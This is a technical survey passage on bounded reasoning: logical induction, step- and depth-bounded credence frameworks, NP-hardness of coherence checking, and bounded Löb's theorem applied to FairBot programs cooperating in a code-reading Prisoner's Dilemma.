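According to *Logical Induction*, the algorithm's running time depends heavily on the order in which it lists the traders and the order in which it tries fractions as prices. The paper describes an expected trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to calculate each day's prices and how quickly those prices approach their limits, but leaves it as an open problem. A reasoner could take more time each day and need fewer days, so the number of days alone doesn't measure how fast it learns.

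Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations and gives simpler ones more weight. Solomonoff's method isn't computable, but the idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding accurate ones is common in practical machine learning. They hope logical induction will be useful in a similar way, and they suggest that designers of practical systems could compare their approximations with an algorithm known to behave well in principle. The theorems support that use only if a designer can show that the approximation keeps the relevant property. An asymptotic guarantee doesn't ensure this for a program that runs for a limited time.

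### Why one method should work for every theorem list

The criterion applies to a reasoner's prices relative to one deductive process, so a reasoner can satisfy it without learning anything. Suppose a language has only a hundred basic sentences, and the process will settle them all on day 1,000,000. A program with the hundred answers written into it can price every sentence correctly at 1 or 0 from the first day. This program satisfies the criterion. Before the sentences are settled, there are only finitely many days of trading, so no trader's possible gains are unlimited. Afterward, only one world is plausible, and no one can gain by trading at correct prices.

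If the process instead refutes a sentence that the program prices at 1, the program fails, because a trader can wait for the refutation and then sell one share of that sentence every day, gaining $1 each time.

A program can use the same trick for arithmetic. It can contain its own copy of the process that lists PA's theorems, run the algorithm on that copy, and ignore whatever theorem list its user supplies. It is then a logical inductor for PA, but it would learn nothing from a list of theorems about another subject. Some researchers therefore think that the criterion is interesting only as a requirement on methods, and that a method should have to satisfy it for every deductive process, since otherwise a program that has the answers in advance counts as doing induction.

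The algorithm in *Logical Induction* meets this stronger requirement, because it takes the deductive process as an input and works for any such process. The problem with finite times remains, though, because a method could set every price to 0 for the first billion days and still satisfy the criterion for every process.

A reasoner that uses the correct final prices from the first day can still violate the criterion, because the criterion counts winnings that are only possible. Suppose such a reasoner always gives "F(n) is 3" a price of 0, and the process refutes the nth of these sentences only on day n². On each day n from the second onwards, a trader can buy n shares of "F(n) is 3" for nothing. The trader can never lose money, and on the day of each purchase there is still a plausible world in which those shares are worth n dollars. It therefore exploits the prices, although all its shares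 turn out to be worthless. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences must approach 0 as n grows, but it can't set them all to 0 in advance.

### The chain and the digit in both accounts

A step-bounded logic gives a definite answer for every budget n, but only about conclusions the agent can reach. The table compares an agent that can use modus ponens four times in each bout of reasoning, and remembers its conclusions, with a logical inductor whose deductive process has released the premises of the chain.

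| | Agent with four inferences per bout | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| p4 | Derives it in the first bout | Price converges to 1, with no deadline |
| p10 | Derives it in the third bout | Price converges to 1, with no deadline |
| A chain of n links, considered on day n | Reaches the end in one bout only if n is at most 4 | Price of "the premises imply the conclusion" approaches 1 as n grows |
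| "The 10^100th digit of π is a 7" | Can derive neither this nor its negation within any realistic number of bouts | Price converges to 1 or 0, with no constraint on any given day |
| The nth sentence about remote digits, on day n | Can derive neither the sentence nor its negation for large n | Price approaches 0.1 if the digits look random |

The third row shows the difference most clearly. For each n, the sentence that the premises of an n-link chain imply its conclusion is a tautology, and a program can write it down quickly. A logical inductor therefore assigns a probability above 0.99 to all but finitely many of these sentences on the corresponding day. The agent with four inferences per bout handles only the first four chains if it has one bout for each. However, we can't tell which chains the logical inductor will assign 0.99 or less, and the ten-link chain could be one of them.

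Where it applies, the step-bounded guarantee is more useful to someone who has to rely on a program's answers today. If we know the program's rules, budget and premises, we can work out whether it will derive p4, whereas we can't infer anything about the probability a program currently assigns to p4 just from knowing that it is a logical inductor.

Beyond the step budget, only the logical inductor has any guarantee. The agent with a step budget had no reason to prefer "the next million digits include a 7" to "the next million digits include no 7". For a logical inductor, we can replace this pair with a list of pairs about blocks of a million digits at more and more remote positions. If the digits look random, the fraction of blocks without a 7 should be about 0.9^1,000,000, or roughly 1 in 10^45,757. The price of "this block includes a 7" must then approach almost exactly 1, and the price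 of its negation almost exactly 0. This justifies the ordinary judgment that such blocks, in general, almost certainly include a 7, but it doesn't establish how much computation a reasoner needs before it should make that judgment about the million digits after the 10^100th.

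## Credences and belief functions with a reasoning budget

Step-bounded logics limit how much an agent can reason but don't assign credences. Logical inductors do assign them, but without deadlines. Two systems try to combine a fixed budget with degrees of belief. In the first, the agent can make n inferences and spreads its credence over impossible worlds. The second limits how many assumptions an agent can nest when it reasons by cases.

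### Probabilities on impossible worlds

Skipper and Bjerring start from the impossible worlds of their earlier logic of belief, where any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences counts as a world. The agent assigns a probability to each world it considers possible, and the probabilities add up to 1. Its credence in a sentence is the total probability of the worlds where that sentence is true.

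To reason for n steps, the agent replaces each world with one of its n-expansions. An n-expansion keeps the world's sentences and may add others that are at most n steps of reasoning away. The chosen expansion has the same probability as the world it replaces. (The paper's definition doesn't cover the case where two worlds expand into the same set of sentences, where we have to add their probabilities.) The formula ⟨n⟩(Cr(B) ≥ 0.8) is true if the agent can choose expansions that give it a credence of at least 0.8 in B.

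Suppose an agent whose only rule is modus ponens considers three worlds possible:

| Probability | Sentences at first | Sentences after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A, A→B | A, A→B, B |
| 0.4 | A, A→B, ¬B | A, A→B, ¬B, B |
| 0.2 | ¬A, ¬B | ¬A, ¬B |

At first the agent has credence 0.8 in A, 0.8 in A→B and 0.6 in ¬B. Its credence in B is 0, because no world contains B. One use of modus ponens adds B to the first two worlds, which raises the agent's credence in B to 0.8 and leaves its credence in ¬B at 0.6. Its credences in B and ¬B add up to 0.6 before the inference and 1.4 after it, so the agent is incoherent both times.

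### Three theorems about what the agent can reach

Skipper and Bjerring prove three results, each a weaker version of something coherence demands immediately:

- **Preservation.** If A n-entails B and the agent has credence x in A, it can reach a credence of at least x in B in n steps.
- **Certainty.** If the rules prove A from no premises in n steps, the agent can reach credence 1 in A in n steps.
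- **Conditionality.** If A n-entails B, the agent can reach credence 1 in B given A in n steps.

A student whose budget is large enough to prove Peirce's Law can therefore have credence 0.9 in it for now and become certain of it by reasoning. Here is the proof of preservation:

1. The worlds where A is true have a total probability of x.
2. If one of them is an impossible world, A is among its sentences. Since A n-entails B, this world has an n-expansion that adds B and nothing else.
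3. If one of them is a possible world, B is already true there, provided that the rules are sound.
4. Let the agent replace each world in line 2 with the expansion that adds B, and leave all other worlds as they are. It may do this because every world is an expansion of itself.
5. The probabilities haven't changed, so the worlds where B is true now have a total probability of at least x. The total may be higher, because B may also be true in worlds where A isn't.

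The other two proofs work the same way. For certainty, the agent adds A to every impossible world, and for conditionality it adds B to the impossible worlds that contain A.

The theorem has a single premise, but the argument also works for several if we use the total probability of the worlds that contain all of them. Suppose the agent has credence 0.99 in each of the eleven premises of the implication chain. Each premise is missing from worlds with a total probability of 0.01, so the worlds that contain all eleven have a total probability of at least 0.89. Ten uses of modus ponens add p10 to each of these worlds, so the agent can reach a credence of at least 0.89 in p10 in ten steps. A coherent agent must have at least that credence from the start. With a budget of four, the agent can reach at least 0.95 in p4, which depends on only five premises, but its credence in p10 may still be 0.

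If A and B are each within n steps of a world, then "A and B" is within 2n+1 steps. Skipper and Bjerring give the limit as n+1, which isn't true in general. A world that contains only "A and C" and "B and D" is one step from A and one step from B, but three steps from "A and B", because the agent must derive both parts before it can join them. The 2n+1 limit agrees with Bjerring and Skipper's earlier theorem that the steps needed for separate inferences add up.

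### A new definition of conditional credence

Bayesians usually define the credence in B given A as Cr(A and B)/Cr(A). This doesn't work with impossible worlds, because a world can contain both A and B without containing the sentence "A and B". After the inference in the example, A and B are true in exactly the same worlds, but no world contains "A and B", so the usual formula gives 0/0.8 = 0.

Skipper and Bjerring instead divide the total probability of the worlds where A and B are both true by the total probability of the worlds where A is true. In the example, this makes the agent's credence in B given A 0.8/0.8 = 1. Bayes' theorem still holds, because the worlds where both sentences are true are the same whichever sentence we condition on. For instance, the agent's credence in A given ¬B is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, which equals Cr(¬B|A) × Cr(A)/Cr(¬B) = 0.5 × 0.8/0.6. But given A, the agent has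 credence 1 in B and 0.5 in ¬B, so its conditional credences can be incoherent too.

### Reasoning never lowers a credence

In the example, the agent's credence in ¬B stayed at 0.6 even after it had derived B in a world containing ¬B. The same thing happens in general. The following derivation isn't in the paper, but it uses only the paper's definitions. It applies to any sentence that isn't itself about credences:

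1. A sentence is true at an impossible world if the world contains it. An expansion keeps all the world's sentences, so the sentence is still true there.
2. A possible world is its own only expansion, and the truth of the sentence there doesn't depend on the agent's credences. So it is still true there as well.
3. The agent never discards a world, even if the world contains a contradiction, and every world keeps its probability.
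4. So the worlds where the sentence was true have the same total probability as before, and other worlds may join them. The agent's credence in the sentence can rise or stay the same, but it can't fall.

Sentences about credences are an exception, because "the agent has credence 0 in B" may be true at a possible world before the agent reasons and false afterwards.

This also corrects Skipper and Bjerring's remark that [n](Cr(A) = x), meaning that the agent has credence x in A whatever n steps it takes, is true exactly when Cr(A) = x is true now. The remark holds when x is 1 but can fail when x is less than 1. For example, the agent with three worlds has credence 0 in B now, and one use of modus ponens raises it to 0.8. The remark becomes correct if we replace "= x" with "≥ x".

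Given this result, we cannot represent an agent that loses confidence in a claim by refuting it. Suppose an agent considers ten worlds possible, each with probability 0.1. Each contains the axioms of arithmetic and a different guess about the 100th decimal digit of π. The agent then calculates that the digit is 9. All ten worlds now contain "the digit is 9", so the agent has credence 1 in that sentence, but it still has credence 0.1 in each of the other nine. Suppose it is offered ten bets, one on each digit, that each pay $100 if they win. Before the calculation it would have paid $100 for all ten. Now it would pay $190, although only one can win, so calculating the digit correctly has left it open to a Dutch book.

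An obvious repair is to discard any world that comes to contain a sentence and its negation, as Solaki's model does, and scale up the probabilities of the rest. In the example with three worlds, this removes the second world and leaves the agent with credence 2/3 in B and 1/3 in ¬B, which is coherent. But the preservation theorem no longer holds in its original form, because the premises A and A→B were true together with probability 0.8 and the agent's credence in B is only 2/3. The repair also fails if every world turns out to be contradictory, since no probability is left to scale up.

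### Two objections to the framework

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds explain mistakes in reasoning. In *Logical omniscience*, he describes a weak chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knows how the bishop moves and would agree with each step of an explanation, so they would learn nothing new from it. If the player had some credence that the move was safe, they would have some credence in a situation where it is safe. That situation can't be one where the bishop is unable to move, since the player knows it can. Schwarz thinks the player has the information but fails to access it.

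The step budget answers part of this objection. If the player simply hasn't worked out the checkmate, we can use worlds that don't contain "this move allows checkmate", without describing any strange situation. The budget also accounts for people's ability to put two or three facts together but not seven or eight, which Schwarz thinks existing models miss. However, the objection still applies when the player is confident that the move is safe, because this requires worlds that contain that false sentence alongside the rules of chess. Schwarz also thinks we shouldn't assume people store information as sentences, and a model that counts inference steps does assume this.

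Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the framework describes what an agent can infer, not what it should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if agents are only obliged to do what they can, then their abilities at least limit their obligations. They doubt that a formal theory should go further and require particular inferences, because an agent that made every inference it could would fill its mind with trivial conclusions. An agent that never reasons therefore breaks no rule of their theory. The theory gives very little help in judging whether a program's credences are reasonable given its budget.

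### Counting assumptions instead of steps

A second way to limit reasoning comes from a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

More than 80% of people in experiments get this wrong, most by choosing "cannot be determined". According to Mental Floss' *This 'Marriage' Logic Puzzle Stumps Over 70 Percent of People*, 72% of about 200,000 people who answered a similar question in *The Guardian* in 2016 got it wrong. The correct answer is "yes". If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If Anne is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

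The solution takes only a few steps, but one has to assume something about Anne that one doesn't know. D'Agostino (2015), in *An Informational View of Classical Logic*, calls this "virtual information", as opposed to the actual information an agent has. Depth-bounded logic limits how much virtual information an agent can use.

At depth 0, the agent uses only actual information. It can apply rules such as modus ponens, inferring q from "p or q" and ¬p, and inferring "p or q" from p. None of the rules involves making an assumption and dropping it later. The agent can know that "p or q" is true without knowing which part is true, as when a website reports that either the username or the password is wrong. But it can't prove any tautology without premises, not even "p or not p".

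For k ≥ 1, a conclusion follows at depth k if there is some sentence β such that the conclusion follows at depth k−1 both when we add β to the premises and when we add ¬β. The sentence β must be a premise, the conclusion, or a part of one of them. Levesque's puzzle needs one such pair of assumptions, so an agent can solve it at depth 1.

Peirce's Law, ((p→q)→p)→p, also has depth 1. If we assume p, the law follows because its consequent is p. If we assume ¬p, then p→q is true, so (p→q)→p is false, and the law follows because its antecedent is false.

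In *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics*, D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay show that these logics approach classical propositional logic as k grows. For each fixed k, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a conclusion follows. In *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic*, D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil (2025) outline an extension to sentences with "every" and "some".

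The depth limit k and the step budget n measure different things. The implication chain has depth 0, even if it has a million links, because modus ponens doesn't involve an assumption. An agent that believes every depth-0 consequence of its beliefs believes p10 as soon as it believes the premises. It still isn't omniscient in the classical sense, because the depth-0 rules leave out reasoning by cases. D'Agostino recognises that even these inferences take resources, but sets this aside because a fast program can find them. People often fail Levesque's puzzle although the argument is short, which suggests that depth matters for them. But n is the better measure for a program that uses up part of its budget on every inference.

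### Belief functions that become sharper with depth

Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, use depth-bounded logic to build degrees of belief. The agent starts with a set of cases, each given by a sentence and a weight, and the weights add up to 1. To reason one level deeper, it splits a case into two by assuming some sentence β in one and ¬β in the other, and divides the case's weight between them. The depth-k belief in a sentence is the total weight of the cases that prove it at depth 0, and its plausibility is the total weight of the cases that don't refute it at depth 0.

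One of their examples is an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. A third of the balls are red, and the other two thirds are yellow or green in unknown proportions. The agent gives weight 1/3 to "red" and 2/3 to "yellow or green":

| Sentence | Belief at depth 0 | Belief at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 1/3 |
| Green | 0 | 1/3 |
| Yellow or green | 2/3 | 2/3 |

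Unlike probabilities, the beliefs at depth 0 aren't additive. The beliefs in "yellow" and "green" add up to 0, but belief in "yellow or green" is 2/3, because the second case proves this sentence but neither of its parts. At depth 1, the agent considers separately what would follow if the ball were yellow and if it weren't. The table assumes that the agent divides the weight of 2/3 equally between these two possibilities, though Baldi and Hosni don't require this.

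The gap between belief and plausibility represents missing information. "Yellow" has belief 0 and plausibility 2/3 at depth 0, whereas a single probability of 1/3 would be the same whether or not the agent knew the proportions. Baldi and Hosni (2020), in *Depth-bounded Belief functions*, discuss a similar example by David Schmeidler, in which someone has no evidence about a stranger's coin and plenty of evidence that their own coin is fair. A probability of 1/2 for heads would be the same for both coins. The approach follows Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence, which also gives up additivity. Shafer keeps classical logic, but here an agent without information about p can have belief less than 1 even in "p or not p".

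As the agent reasons more deeply, its belief in a sentence never falls here either, and the sentence's plausibility never rises. This is because when a case is split, the new cases keep everything it proved or refuted. The agent can still become more doubtful, because plausibility is the upper limit and can fall. Belief in a sentence and belief in its negation never add up to more than 1, since a case that proves both is contradictory and has weight 0.

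In Levesque's puzzle, the answer "yes" has belief 0 and plausibility 1 at depth 0. At depth 1 it has belief 1, however the agent divides the weight between Anne being married and unmarried.

### How the beliefs approach probabilities

Baldi and Hosni prove that any coherent probability distribution over finitely many basic sentences equals one of their belief functions at some depth. For the chain's eleven sentences, the agent can split on p0, then on p1, and so on. At depth 11 it has 2,048 cases, one for each combination of truth values, and can give each case its usual probability. Conversely, if the agent's splits eventually settle every sentence, its beliefs converge to coherent probabilities.

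These results assume that the agent never gives weight to a case with a contradiction it can't detect at depth 0. Here is an example of such a case:

"p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q", "not p or not q".

No combination of true and false makes all four sentences true, but the depth-0 rules aren't enough to show this. At depth 1, assuming p leads to both q and ¬q, and so does assuming ¬p. If the agent had given this case all its weight, neither assumption would leave a consistent case to receive it. Baldi and Hosni note that an agent that discovered a contradiction would have to move the weight to other cases, but they leave this out to keep the definitions simple. They assume that their agent has no contradictory cases, whereas Skipper and Bjerring's agent keeps its contradictory worlds. A real agent can't check Baldi and Hosni's assumption without doing the deeper reasoning it hasn't had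 time for.

The agent also has to choose good assumptions. To settle "(p or not p) or q" at depth 1, it should split on p, which proves the sentence in both cases. If it splits on q, the ¬q case remains unsettled. The theorem that an agent has belief 1 in everything provable at depth k applies only if its splits settle the sentence in as many cases as possible. Baldi and Hosni think a reasoner of depth k ought to split this way, so their theory includes requirements for the agent that Skipper and Bjerring's doesn't. But finding the best split can take a lot of work, which isn't counted toward the depth limit.

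*Non-Monotonic Bounded Reasoners* (Baldi and D'Asaro, 2025) combines depth limits with logics in which an extra premise can make an agent withdraw an earlier conclusion. Withdrawals become less common as the depth limit k grows, and the logics are meant to approach classical logic.

### Why checking coherence is hard

A limited agent might still aim at full coherence if it could easily test its credences. Suppose it has credence 0.8 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.6 in "if A then B". The conditional is true only if A is false or B is true, which has a probability of at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the credences are incoherent. This case is easy to check, but with n basic sentences there are 2ⁿ combinations of truth values to consider.

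Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that testing a list of credences for coherence is NP-complete. This means that a program can quickly check a proposed solution, here a distribution that fits the credences, and that a fast method for finding solutions would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. If any distribution fits the credences in m sentences, so does a short one that gives positive probability to at most m+1 combinations of truth values.

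The test is hard even if every sentence has the form "x or y", where x and y are basic sentences or their negations. Without probabilities, a program can quickly find out whether sentences like these can all be true together. The proof starts from another NP-complete problem, which is whether one can colour the points of a network with three colours so that linked points always differ:

1. For each point and each colour, take a sentence stating that the point has that colour, and give it probability 1/3.
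2. Give probability 1 to the sentences stating that no point has two colours and that no linked points share one. Each has the form "not x or not y".
3. If these probabilities are coherent, some combination with positive probability obeys all the sentences in line 2. Each point's three colours exclude one another and have probabilities that add up to 1, so every point also has a colour. The combination is therefore a correct colouring.
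4. If there is a correct colouring, swapping its colours in rotation gives two more. Giving each of the three probability 1/3 produces exactly the probabilities in lines 1 and 2, so they are coherent.

So a fast test for coherence would also solve the colouring problem. But for some lists of credences, Georgakopoulos and colleagues do give a fast test. It works when the sentences have at most two parts and their basic sentences aren't linked in a loop, as in the implication chain.

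Baldi and Hosni show that a comparable problem for their belief functions takes polynomial time for each fixed k. Given a list of constraints on the agent's beliefs, their algorithm looks for a depth-k belief function that satisfies them. It considers only assumptions that are parts of the sentences in the constraints, and uses the same assumptions in every starting case. If there are s such parts, the assumptions can be chosen in at most s^(2^k − 1) ways. For s = 100, that allows 100 choices at depth 1, a million at depth 2 and 10^14 at depth 3. With the paper's essentially brute-force search, the method is practical only for very small k. Baldi and Hosni leave open which k is adequate for a given application.

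Passing this test doesn't show that credences are coherent. At depth 0 the program accepts belief 1 in the conjunction of the four contradictory sentences above. The program can also reject coherent credences. If the only constraint is that belief in φ is at most 0.1, there is no solution, because the agent has to divide all its weight among the sentences in the constraints, and φ is the only one. Adding ¬φ to those sentences solves this problem.

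### Where the starting numbers come from

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) points out that Bayesian decision theory gives no useful guidance to an agent whose choice depends on whether the 10^100th digit of π is 1. An agent with credence 1/10 that the digit is 1 could choose straight away, so we need to know where that credence would come from.

In Skipper and Bjerring's framework, the probabilities of the worlds are given. An agent can start with credence 0.9 that the digit is 1 without conflicting with any of the three theorems. Baldi and Hosni's agent takes its first weights from information such as the proportion of red balls. When it splits a case, it can divide the weight by symmetry, but the result depends on which possibilities it treats as symmetric. The definitions allow it to assign 1/10 to each of the ten possible digits, or 1/2 each to "the digit is 1" and "the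 digit is not 1".

Traders in a logical inductor can also learn that a tenth of the digits are 7s. To see whether Skipper and Bjerring's agent can learn something similar, suppose that each of its worlds specifies, for each of the first eleven decimal digits of π, whether it is a 7. The agent sets the probabilities of the worlds by giving equal weight to two hypotheses, that each digit has a 10% chance of being a 7 and that it has a 50% chance. Its credence that the eleventh digit is a 7 is then 0.3. None of the first ten digits, 1415926535, is a 7. What happens next depends on how the agent finds this out:

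- If someone tells the agent the ten results and it conditions on them one by one, it keeps only the worlds that contain them. Its credence that the eleventh digit is a 7 falls to about 0.101, because the results strongly favour the first hypothesis.
- If the agent calculates the ten digits itself, it adds the results to every world, including the worlds that contradict them. Its credence that the eleventh digit is a 7 stays at 0.3. Conditioning on the results afterwards makes no difference, because every world now contains them.

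With the repair that discards contradictory worlds, the agent also reaches 0.101 by calculation, but only because one of its starting hypotheses was nearly right. If it had given all 2,048 worlds equal probability, its credence about the eleventh digit would have stayed at 1/2, whatever the first ten were. The logical inductor doesn't depend on a lucky choice of hypotheses, because its traders include every efficient betting rule.

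In Baldi and Hosni's theory, an agent can include the digits it has seen in its starting information, then consider separately the cases where the next digit is a 7 and where it isn't. It may use the earlier digits to divide the weight between these cases, but the theory doesn't require it to. After seeing a million digits, a tenth of them 7s, the agent could still give each case a weight of 1/2.

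## Agents that reason about their own proofs and predictions

A program may have to work out what it will prove or predict, or what another program that has read its code will do. In these cases, the program's reasoning can affect whether the sentence it is reasoning about is true, which can't happen when it is working out a digit of π.

### Löb's theorem

PA can express claims about its own proofs, because we can encode every proof as a number. Let □φ be the sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of φ". Anyone who trusts PA will accept □φ → φ, which means that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA itself proves this implication only when it already proves φ:

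if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

For example, let φ be "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7", and suppose the digit is actually a 3. PA then refutes φ, so if PA is consistent, it can't prove φ and, by Löb's theorem, can't prove "if PA proves φ, then φ" either. If φ is "0 = 1", the implication is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, which gives Gödel's result that a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency.

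For an agent with a limited budget, the relevant sentence is □ₖφ, or "φ has a PA proof of at most k symbols". Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, counts symbols because a three-line proof could include a line too long for any computer to store. For any particular φ and k, PA proves □ₖφ → φ, since there are only finitely many strings of at most k symbols to check. If one of them is a proof of φ, PA proves φ, and otherwise PA proves that □ₖφ is false. But writing out this check can take far more than k symbols, so an agent with budget k may never find the proof of □ₖφ → φ.

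### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does.

This changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, so two copies would both cooperate. But adding a comment to one copy's code would make both defect.

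*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced a less fragile program, FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a PA proof that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot's search may never end, so Critch defined FairBotₖ, which searches only proofs of at most k symbols and defects if it finds none. FairBotₖ cooperates with a program that always cooperates, once k is large enough to allow the short proof it needs. For every k, FairBotₖ defects against any program that defects against it, including one that always defects, because PA proves no false sentences about what programs do.

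Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is harder to see, because each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other does, so it seems that both searches should fail and both copies should defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and at first all of them gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

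The argument is simplest for the original FairBot. Let φ be "the two FairBots cooperate". If PA proves φ, both programs eventually find the proof and cooperate. PA can verify this from their code, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

### The argument with a length limit

Let p(k) be "two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate with each other". Critch's proof, applied to this case, goes as follows:

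1. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate. PA can verify this from the code, so it proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k at once.
2. Gödel's technique for self-reference gives us a sentence ψ(k) that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". Here g(k) grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k. We can use (log k)².
3. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. PA can check that proof, and so prove that it exists. This takes more than g(k) symbols, but for large k it still takes far fewer than k.
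4. A proof of ψ(k) and a proof that ψ(k) has a short proof together give a proof of p(k). For large k, this proof has fewer than k symbols, so p(k) is true by line 1.
5. PA can carry out lines 3 and 4 for all large k at once. It therefore proves "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", which is equivalent to ψ(k). So a single proof of some fixed length establishes ψ(k) for all large k.
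6. To prove ψ(k) for one particular k, we substitute that number into the proof from line 5. In binary, k has about log k digits, so this adds only about log k symbols. For large enough k, the total is below g(k).
7. So ψ(k) really does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and by line 5 the copies cooperate.

This avoids an endless series of proofs about proofs, because ψ(k) refers to its own proof. Line 6 depends on how we write numbers. If we wrote k as a row of k strokes, every proof that mentions k would have more than k symbols, and the argument would fail.

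Critch shows that two different programs, even with different budgets, also cooperate when their budgets are large, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does and searches for longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

### What needed repair

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem applies beyond FairBots, to any property p(k) and any computable limit f(k) that grows fast enough to leave room for the proof in line 4. If PA proves for all k that □p(k) → p(k), with f(k) as the limit on proof length, then PA proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. For FairBots, f(k) is k.

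The 2016 statement requires f to grow fast enough, but it doesn't require PA to prove that f does. The following example, which isn't Critch's, shows why this matters. Let f(k) be k if PA has no proof of "0 = 1" with at most k symbols, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute f by checking finitely many strings. If PA is consistent, f(k) is always k, so f grows as fast as FairBot's limit. Now let p(k) be "0 = 1" for every k. PA proves that p(k) has no proof of at most f(k) symbols, because no proof has 0 symbols, and f(k) is k only when there is no proof of at most k symbols. PA therefore proves the implication that the theorem requires, and the theorem would then imply that PA proves "0 = 1".

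The argument fails at line 5, where PA itself must prove that the combined proof is short enough. PA can't do this here, because a proof that f keeps growing would also prove that PA is consistent.

According to *Math for AI safety*, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. *Math for AI safety* calls the requirement "internal domination", meaning that the proof system itself must prove that f outgrows the other lengths. PA can easily prove that k outgrows any power of log k, so FairBotₖ meets the requirement as long as PA can also prove a suitable limit on the length of the proof in line 3.

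### How large k must be

Critch expected, but did not prove, that checking a proof inside the system would take a number of symbols proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced this assumption with a theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Working in PA with one extra axiom about the two actions, they proved that if a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove this fact in a number of symbols bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ.

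Duclaux and colleagues formalized the whole theory in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. About 96,000 of those lines prove the limit on the length of checking proofs. The result confirms that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate for all sufficiently large k, but it doesn't give a value of k at which cooperation begins.

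The degree-16 bound is enough for line 3, but the resulting threshold could be enormous. With g(k) = (log k)², the checking proof could have up to about (log k)^32 symbols. Using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants, this stays below k only once k exceeds 2^256, or about 10^77. A different g or a better bound would change this figure, so the real threshold may be far lower.

*Math for AI safety* lists the general question as an open problem: given a proof of □P → P with k symbols, how long can the shortest proof of P be? A polynomial bound with explicit constants would let us calculate how large a budget two FairBots need to cooperate. As a first experiment, the paper suggests running bounded proof searches in a weak system for two simple programs and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

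A small k might not make the programs practical, because k limits the length of proofs and not the time spent searching for them. An alphabet of 30 symbols can form more than 10^147 strings of 100 symbols. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what the programs would do instead of running them.

Some results hold for every k, with no threshold. Duclaux and colleagues consider a mirror image of FairBotₖ that cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions against each other. No opponent can exploit FairBotₖ, so FairBotₖ must be the one that defects. This result answers a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open in 2022.

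### Proving that a search fails

Two FairBots cooperate because their searches succeed. Proving that a search fails can be harder. For example, another of Duclaux and colleagues' programs searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. So it finds no proof and defects. The sentence "this program defects against its copy" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

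This leaves the outcome of some matches unknown. Suppose FairBotₖ plays a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is one particular other program. Since FairBotₖ isn't that program, the search fails and the program cooperates. But FairBotₖ cooperates only if it can prove this within k symbols, so it must prove that a search with the same length limit fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that, for large k, such a proof would lead to a second proof, also of about k symbols, that the system can't prove a contradiction in about k symbols. They report that it is unknown whether this second proof exists. If it doesn't, FairBotₖ defects against a program that cooperates with it.

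### How long a proof of bounded consistency must be

Let Con(N) be the statement that no contradiction has a PA proof of at most N symbols. Con(N) takes only about log N symbols to write. If PA is consistent, Con(N) is true for every N, and PA can prove each case by checking every string of at most N symbols. That proof would be exponentially long in N, but Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) describes much better bounds on proof length.

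Harvey Friedman and Pudlák each showed that a PA proof of Con(N) needs at least N^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. Their proofs adapt Gödel's argument, using the sentence "this sentence has no proof of at most N symbols". If that sentence were false, PA would prove something false. So it must be true, and every proof of it has more than N symbols. But there is a short derivation of it in PA from Con(M), where M is a polynomial in N, so the shortest proof of Con(M) can't be much shorter than N symbols.

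PA has proofs of Con(N) whose length is polynomial in N. A proof of at most N symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. PA can define truth for these formulas and prove that every line of such a proof is true, so no such proof ends in "0 = 1".

The length also depends on which theory we reason in and which theory the statement is about:

| Statement | Proof written in | Length of the shortest proof |
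|---|---|---|
| PA has no contradiction within N symbols | PA | At least N^ε, at most polynomial in N |
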